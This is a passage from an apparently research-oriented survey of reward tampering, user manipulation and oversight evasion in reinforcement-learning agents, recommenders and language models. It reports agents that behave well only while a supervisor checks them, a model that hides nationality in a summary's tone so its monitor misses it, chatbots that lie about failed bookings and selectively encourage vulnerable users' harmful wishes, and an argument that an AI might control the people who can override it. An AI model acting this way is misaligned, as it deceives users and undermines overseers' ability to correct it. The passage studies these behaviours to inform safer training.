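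*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines a related case, in which a supervisor sometimes overrides the agent's action. It compares four algorithms. Q-learning assumes the agent will be able to take the best action in the next state. Virtual Sarsa uses the next action the policy chose, while empirical Sarsa uses the action that took place after any override. Evolution strategies try whole policies and keep those with the highest total score.

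In their test, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. In either setting, it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. If it chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation, and aborts the episode if the policy would exploit the flaw there.

| Algorithm | Where it goes | In simulation | In reality | Usual reward |
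|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | exploits, but the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | exploits, but avoids going there | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | completes the task | exploits | 3 |

All 100 training runs gave these results. An honest agent would earn 2. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves well when the supervisor checks it and badly afterwards. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward are preferable because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

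Q-learning and virtual Sarsa provably converge to the policy that would be best if nobody ever overrode them, provided they keep trying every action in every state. Ignoring overrides helped in one gridworld, where these two algorithms left their off switch alone while the other two algorithms tested disabled it. It hurt in another, where they drank whisky that made their later moves erratic and the other two avoided it.

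Q-learning did rig its reward in the parent gridworld, because a parent's answer changes the state there and Q-learning takes every change of state into account. Langlois and Everitt note that it would also avoid the whisky if the designers described drunkenness as part of the environment instead of as an override. Choosing Q-learning therefore protects against steering only where it works through a part of the world that the algorithm ignores.

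### Limiting how far ahead the agent plans

The experiments from 2020 and 2021 used small or purpose-built agents. The main successor to the approval agents in REALab is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The agent still learns to take actions that help later, but only if the overseer can see why they would.

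They used causal influence diagrams to prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It therefore has no reason to make a later evaluation easier to pass, the way the forum bot did when it gave out the password. It may still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

One experiment comes close to online reward learning, because the agent writes part of its own scoring rule. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which earned points for each test it passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. MONA used the same rewards but did not pass the reward for the code back to the test-writing step. Across ten training runs of each method, MONA had a lower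 measured score and produced better code.

In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from its own summary. The data was designed so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, which the monitor didn't detect. MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

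This protection disappeared when Farquhar and colleagues changed how they computed approval. They let a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval, instead of judging the summary directly. The model again learned to encode nationality, because the frozen copy responded to it. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on what happens when somebody carries it out.

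*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) follows up a third experiment, a gridworld in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and score twice. According to the original team's data, agents did this 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA, which produced the intended behaviour in 99.9% of episodes. Heath replaced the perfect approval used in that version of MONA with simple classifiers that had to learn what to approve of. The best run showed no cheating, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original, and cautions that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat.

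MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that just returns the expected test outputs. It also reduces performance wherever the best plan would surprise the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which expert players first took for a blunder. The MONA team advised against using the method on early 2025 systems because those systems were too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to do much harm. They also describe intermediate versions that plan a fixed number of steps ahead. In the camera gridworld, longer horizons made the agent more capable and more likely to block the camera.

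Another recent approach keeps long-range planning. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) develops a practical training method from an older idea, analysed by Everitt and colleagues, that an agent should judge future outcomes by its current goal. In its experiments, the method reached optimal returns in settings where a competing family of methods often either hacked the reward or failed to learn the best policy.

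### Comparison with the counterfactual method

| Method | What the designers must supply | What it prevents | Tests with a learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual learning | a default policy, and an agent that can work out what would have happened under it | any gain from steering the learned reward | a gridworld with 36 states |
| Decoupled approval | accurate approval, even of actions not taken, and corruption that affects all scores equally | learning to tamper from inflated scores | neural networks in REALab, with simulated approval |
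| MONA | an overseer who can judge in advance whether an action is useful | plans that use one step to make a later reward easier | language models and a gridworld |
| Context swapping | separate copies of the environment | profiting from one's own earlier changes to the environment | worked in two toy tests, failed in a simulated news service |

The training methods have had more demanding tests, and their agent needs no model of how its feedback might go wrong, but they require more of the supervisor. In the parent gridworld, for example, an undecided child whose training rewards only the next move always takes the money, which is one step away and worth 4.9 at even odds, because no other first move earns any reward. The child has no incentive to rig its goal, but it never asks a parent and so learns nothing about what its goal should be. To get the child to ask its mother, a supervisor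 would have to approve of moves towards her, and so would already have to know that her answer is the one that counts. The counterfactual method also requires someone to settle that question, when choosing the default policy, but its agent can then find its own way to her.

The methods also differ when the agent's bad behaviour leads its supervisors to change their minds. A counterfactual agent ignores the change, as in the envelope example. A decoupled agent learns from it, because the score for that action has gone down. But a decoupled agent would learn in the same way from a supervisor it had talked into approving of the action.

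## Checking for influence on the person who gives the feedback

Neither of the 2020 tests measures changes in people, such as when an agent talks its teacher into approving of an action. Koen Holtman objects that a reward fixed in advance as how much the teacher smiles passes both tests, but gives the agent a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that makes people smile.

Suppose the teacher smiles on six days out of ten if the agent does good work, and on all ten if the agent uses the drug. With a reward of 1 per smiling day, the agent gets 10 for using the drug and 6 for good work. The earlier repairs don't change this. The counterfactual method returns the smile function for any default policy, and in the algebraic repair every correction is zero because no action shifts the average.

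### Steering the goal and steering the person

An agent can steer which goal it learns, as the forum bot does when it hands out the password. An agent with a settled goal can also change people because that is an efficient way to achieve it. Either can happen without the other. The AI that writes "cake" or "death" on the ground chooses its goal without affecting anybody, while the smile agent's goal stays the same when it drugs its teacher. The 2020 tests cover only whether an agent steers which goal it learns.

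Whether an assistant counts as steering its goal can depend on how the designers write the goal down. Suppose an assistant's reward is whatever its user thinks of its work at the end. We can write this as a learning process that returns the user's final standards, which is riggable if the assistant can change those standards. We can also write it as a single reward function that gives each complete history the score the user would give it at the end. This version passes both tests because there is nothing left to learn. Both versions give every history the same score, so the assistant behaves the same way under either. A designer could therefore pass the tests by rewriting the process without changing anything for the user.

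Holtman thought the mathematical route of the 2020 paper was most likely a dead end, though uninfluenceability might still be worth having. Holtman also worried that if people's feedback can clearly be influenced in the real world, a prior that rules this out must contain strange assumptions, which could make the agent unsafe or very inefficient. Holtman looked for a toy example to show this clearly but didn't find one. The example of the child who wrongly believes that a ghost answers for both parents comes close.

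As a remedy, Holtman proposes a causal model that separates the teacher's mind, or at least some of its effects, from the rest of the environment. Designers could then use causal diagrams or indifference methods to remove the agent's incentive to change the separated part.

If the designers decided that the smile reward was a bad goal and tried to fix it by penalising drugs, they would also have to list every other unacceptable way of producing a smile. The main reason for learning rewards is that such lists are hard to write.

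Even a better goal might not be enough. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent that is certain its goal is human welfare. This agent has no reason to destroy humanity, but it may have a reason to manage the few people who can override it. Suppose 10 people in a population of 1,000 hold the override, and controlling them would ruin only their welfare. The agent would lose 1% of its goal, so it would benefit from controlling them if doing so secured more than 1%. The argument assumes that the agent sees no value in being corrected. An agent that expects oversight to improve its results has a reason to keep it, and one that is uncertain about its goal prefers to defer to people under some conditions, as in an assistance game.

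The objection is therefore right about what the tests cover, but it is no reason to drop them. The remedy is harder to assess, because a designer who has modelled the teacher's mind still has to decide which changes to it are unwanted. Ruling out every change would prevent the teacher from learning anything from the agent or coming to like strawberries.

### Which version of the person should count?

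The standard model of reinforcement learning has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how the person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the world. The model assumes that the designers know all the reward functions and how the person changes, so any difficulty isn't due to missing information.

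The main example is Bob, who could become a conspiracy theorist. Each day, a system either shows him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next day, or does nothing, which returns him to his ordinary self. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions as follows:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

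Suppose Bob starts as his ordinary self and the episode lasts ten days. By ordinary Bob's standards, doing nothing every day is worth 100 and showing the content every day is worth −1,000. By converted Bob's standards, doing nothing is worth −1,000 and showing the content is worth 1,000. No policy is best by both standards, so someone has to choose which standards to use.

An obvious choice is to score each day by Bob's preferences on that day. Over ten days, showing the content scores −100 on the first day and 100 on each of the other nine, for a total of 800, against 100 for doing nothing. In an episode of H days, showing the content scores 100H − 200 and doing nothing scores 10H, so converting Bob gives the higher score in any episode of three or more days. Recommender systems that maximise long-term clicks use roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences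 at the time.

The paper compares eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What it does to ordinary Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is each day | converts him | rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob at the end | converts him, even in a single day | ignores what he wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | Bob at the start | leaves him alone | if he starts converted, keeps him converted |
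| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been each day if the system had done nothing | leaves him alone | can't help people improve on how they would have changed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is each day, but the system must not alter how he changes | leaves him alone | often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Bob today, ignoring the future | leaves him alone | less capable, and can still influence people |
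| Privileged reward | one version, chosen by the designers | depends on the version | the designers must say which Bob is right |
| ParetoUD | every version, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | leaves him alone | often allows only inaction |

Some of the objectives that protect Bob fail in other examples. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that maximises the initial reward encourages him to write, and keeps doing so after he has become a poet and scores every step at −10. The natural shifts objective does the same, because Derek would have kept his ambition if the assistant had done nothing. This objective closely resembles the counterfactual method with inaction as the default policy, so a counterfactual learner with that default would also keep serving Derek's original goal after he came to hate the result.

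Myopia fails in an example about clickbait, which gets more engagement today but makes users distrust the system tomorrow. A system that considers only today's reward always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. In Bob's case, planning further ahead makes the influence worthwhile. The paper proves a general version of Bob's case for two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the person's long-run average reward can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will bring about the change once its horizon is long enough. Since both short and long horizons can lead to harmful influence, no horizon is safe in general.

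ParetoUD is the most cautious objective. Each day of conspiracy content lowers ordinary Bob's total by 110 compared with doing nothing, so ParetoUD rejects any policy that includes even one such day. This is reassuring for Bob, but a second example is mathematically identical. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and inaction at 10, while energised Diana scores them at 100 and −100. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her. But no rule that uses only the numbers can nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

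To defend real-time reward by arguing that Bob is better off converted if the scores are correct, one has to add up the scores of different versions of Bob as though they were on one scale. Ordinary Bob could try to prevent his conversion by making his penalty grow with the length of the episode, but converted Bob could then raise his scores too, and there is no natural place to stop.

These examples prove that each objective can fail, but not that failures are common. They also depend on the chosen reward values. If converted Bob scored the content at 9 instead of 100, a system that maximised real-time reward would leave him alone. The paper concludes that designers must either accept a system that often does nothing or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable.

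### Simulated recommenders

Unlike Bob's system, which has an exact model of how he will change, a recommender has to learn how its users change from their clicks. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) tested whether a standard algorithm would learn this. The agent used Q-learning to make 30 recommendations per episode from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, with a reward of 1 for each click. Showing left-wing or right-wing users an item from the opposite side made them more likely to click on their own side's items, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research into polarisation on social media.

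We can see the incentive by counting clicks. One simulated user starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking on left-wing items and 0.1 for the other sources, so 30 left-wing items would get 12 clicks on average. If showing seven right-wing items first raises the probability for left-wing items to its maximum of 0.75, the agent gets 0.7 clicks on average from those seven and 17.25 from the 23 left-wing items that follow, or about 18 in total. The agent would still get more than 12 clicks if it took 16 right-wing items to reach the maximum.

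The agent learned this plan. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the episode finding out what they liked, the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing content, and the second half showing them left-wing content. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not try to polarise the centrist, on whom its recommendations had no effect. The same pattern appeared with users it had not encountered in training, and across several training runs.

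A much simpler recommender earned about as much reward as the agent. It recommended at random for the first third of the episode, then stuck to the source with the most clicks. Its random phase would also have polarised some users, but by chance rather than by design. So the agent polarised users even though the gain over a less manipulative policy was small.

This recommender doesn't learn a reward function, because a click is always worth 1. Like the smile agent, it influences people in pursuit of a fixed goal, and Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most fixes for reward tampering therefore don't transfer. Those fixes protect hidden parameters of the reward function and assume that the parameters don't affect the rest of the world. In a recommender, the hidden variable is the user's opinion, which affects the next click. If the agent's observations contained no information about the user's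 opinions, it would have nothing to learn from. Kasirzadeh and Evans see more promise in scoring recommendations by a model of the user's preferences, but such a model must somehow account for new interests that people develop on their own.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to build such a model. They represented each simulated user's preferences as a direction on a circle. The users' preferences started near 130 degrees, but users were more predictable, and so easier to please, when their preferences pointed in certain other directions. The researchers trained a neural network on 10,000 recorded ten-step interactions to predict how users' preferences would change under recommenders the users hadn't encountered.

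Carroll and colleagues then scored the items that users chose in three ways: by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have had with a recommender that picked items at random. They use the random recommender to approximate having no recommender. They trained the penalised versions to maximise all three scores together, and the other versions to maximise only the first.

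| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but it changed users' preferences so much that the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. The penalty prevented most of this change, but engagement fell by about 30%, to below that of the plain myopic system. The high sum in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the system was trained to maximise that sum. The trade-off is clearer in the individual scores, where engagement fell and the other two improved.

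These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders on the learned model of users instead, the penalised system still did far better, with a sum of 15.52 against 3.36. But the learned model overestimated the sum for the system without a penalty, at 7.17. It still ranked the two systems correctly, so it could be used to choose between them but not to measure how much harm either would do. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they don't expect this to be true of every real setting.

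### Removing the gain from part of the world

The penalty discourages changes to users whether or not the system gains reward from them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* instead removes that reward, which makes it the closest existing method to Holtman's remedy. The designers mark as *delicate* a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political views. The agent then maximises only the reward that its actions produce through the rest of the world.

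To score an action, the agent imagines taking it while the delicate part develops as it would have under a default action:

value of a = expected total reward if the agent takes a, but the delicate part changes as it would have after the default action

In the paper's small example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1, because the ice cream has melted by then. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. If the designers had thought to add a penalty of 11 for pushing, it would earn −1. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate, so it scores the short route as though the person were still there. That makes the short route worth nothing, and the agent takes the long one.

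The agent still responds to changes that it didn't plan. In another version, it takes a random action 10% of the time and sometimes pushes the person by accident. After a push, it uses the short route, which is now clear. Its average reward rises from 1 to 1.43, but is 0.9 once the penalty for accidental pushes is counted. It's debatable whether we want an agent to benefit from its own accidents, but it has no incentive to cause them.

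Holtman's teacher is a harder case. If the designers mark the teacher's whole mood as delicate, the smile reward doesn't depend on anything the agent does. Good work and the drug get the same score, so the agent has no reason to do good work. If they mark only the level of the drug in the teacher's blood, good work is rewarded again, but so are threats and hypnosis. The method needs a reward that depends partly on something other than the delicate part, and the designers still have to decide what to mark as delicate.

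The larger test used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. The designers marked users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, because they considered it acceptable to earn loyalty through good service. Over 100 runs, the path-specific systems changed users' preferences more slowly than the ordinary system did and predicted clicks about as accurately. They took less than 15% longer to train.

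Preferences still drifted, because users grew to like whatever they saw. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one showed users the same topics repeatedly. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it rarely do harm. The paper compares this to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but survives rough handling. Nobody has a general way to prove that a person's opinions are stable in this sense.

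The paper shows that several earlier methods, including the counterfactual method, decoupled approval and context swapping, can be seen as versions of this approach, so they also rely on stability. When an action has effects over more than one step, experiments alone can't generally measure how much of its effect passes through the delicate part, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

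*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* uses a broader test for this reason. The test compares how the person's reward function changes under the system's best policy with how it would have changed if the system had done nothing, and counts any systematic difference as influence, whether or not the system benefits from it. By this standard, the path-specific recommender still influences its users.

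### Language models trained on users' ratings

In the recommender studies, the researchers specified how users change, but language models can influence people in ways that nobody has specified. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. The experiments are two years old and the models are small by current standards, but the design is the closest in this literature to an agent that learns from the people it serves.

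They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that had already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, who were also language models, and each conversation got a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the next round began with the updated chatbot. There were about 128,000 different conversation openings in four settings:

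| Setting | What users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | to encourage the wish |
| Booking help | hearing that a booking had worked, when the tool had failed | to lie, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | a good short-term experience after making the choice | to leave out the drawbacks |
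| Political questions | agreement | to agree with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and it also appeared in the larger Gemma-2 models, up to 27 billion parameters. Shortening the planning horizon would not have helped much, because the therapy and political conversations were each a single exchange and the manipulation was rewarded immediately. Decoupled approval would not obviously help either, because flattery mainly raises the rating of the flattering reply.

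The researchers had instructed the simulated users to reward these behaviours, so the chatbot unsurprisingly learned them. In a more informative experiment, only 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, and the others rated replies sensibly. The chatbot learned to recognise the vulnerable users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving the rest appropriate advice.

We can see why such a small share is enough by writing the average rating as

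0.98 × (rating from ordinary users) + 0.02 × (rating from vulnerable users)

If the chatbot can tell the groups apart, it can choose its replies to each separately, so the best reply to a vulnerable user doesn't depend on how many there are. A smaller share of vulnerable users gives the training fewer examples to learn from but doesn't change what it rewards. If the chatbot could not tell the groups apart, encouraging everyone would lose far more reward among the 98% than it gained among the vulnerable 2%. Similarly, Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than users because the model usually knows nothing about the rater.

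Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly. The second used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations that looked harmful before the chatbot trained on them. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead discouraged users from booking at all, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

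Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity mostly did not detect the change. The chatbots trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original model, and adding safety examples improved the scores without removing the behaviour. When the researchers had a chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. This is weak evidence about what caused the advice, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

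Williams and colleagues had no real users in their study, but they point to one by Wen and colleagues from the same year in which real people rated the answers. Training on those ratings led models to mislead the raters about whether the models' answers to factual and coding questions were correct. This supports the general mechanism in a lower-stakes setting, but it doesn't show how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs.

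Later work has used more elaborate forms of competition for approval and more elaborate simulated people. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes misalignment that emerges when language models compete for audiences. It also notes growing interest in training language models on simulated users, in the hope that the results will transfer to real ones. If they do, any manipulation a model learns in simulation may transfer too.

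*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a language model to simulate users by predicting whether they will like, share, save, dislike or comment on an item. The training data are 435,000 samples, each with a history of 150 steps, selected from 636 million recorded interactions by 2.5 million people on a Chinese-language platform. Such a simulator could help designers carry out the kind of check that Carroll and colleagues propose before releasing a recommender. But it predicts users' reactions rather than the preferences behind them, so designers would still need a way to tell whether a recommender is serving users better or users have become easier to please.

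### What changes outside the gridworld

The two tests require an explicit prior and learning process, and the gridworld has both. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has no explicit prior, and its training contains no explicit rule for what a thumbs-up implies about a user's wishes. For this model, nobody can compute the averages that the tests compare or find the best policy by counting steps.

The policy also learns by trial and error over sampled replies, so training may fail to find a manipulation that would increase reward. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, where theory suggests manipulation should bring more reward, and saw no significant increase in harm. Training became unstable at that length, so the result may be due to the algorithm's weakness and not to a weak incentive to manipulate.

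The simulated users in the chatbot experiments react to what the agent says, unlike the gridworld's parents, so the chatbot experiments are a more demanding test. But the researchers wrote the instructions that determine what those users reward, just as the gridworld's designers wrote the parents' answers. Both kinds of experiment show what an agent will do if people respond in a certain way.

The distinction between nominal and true value still applies when the feedback comes from a person. In the chatbot experiments, the nominal value is the share of thumbs-ups, and an outside judge's rating of the same conversations can stand in for the true value. If the share of thumbs-ups rises during training while the judge's rating falls, the chatbot is probably exploiting its users. Williams and colleagues found that a language model can judge well in the therapy and political settings, but may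 miss subtler behaviour in the booking and advice settings. The judge also has to see conversations like those in training, because the harm may appear only with particular users. Usually only the company that trains the model has those conversations.
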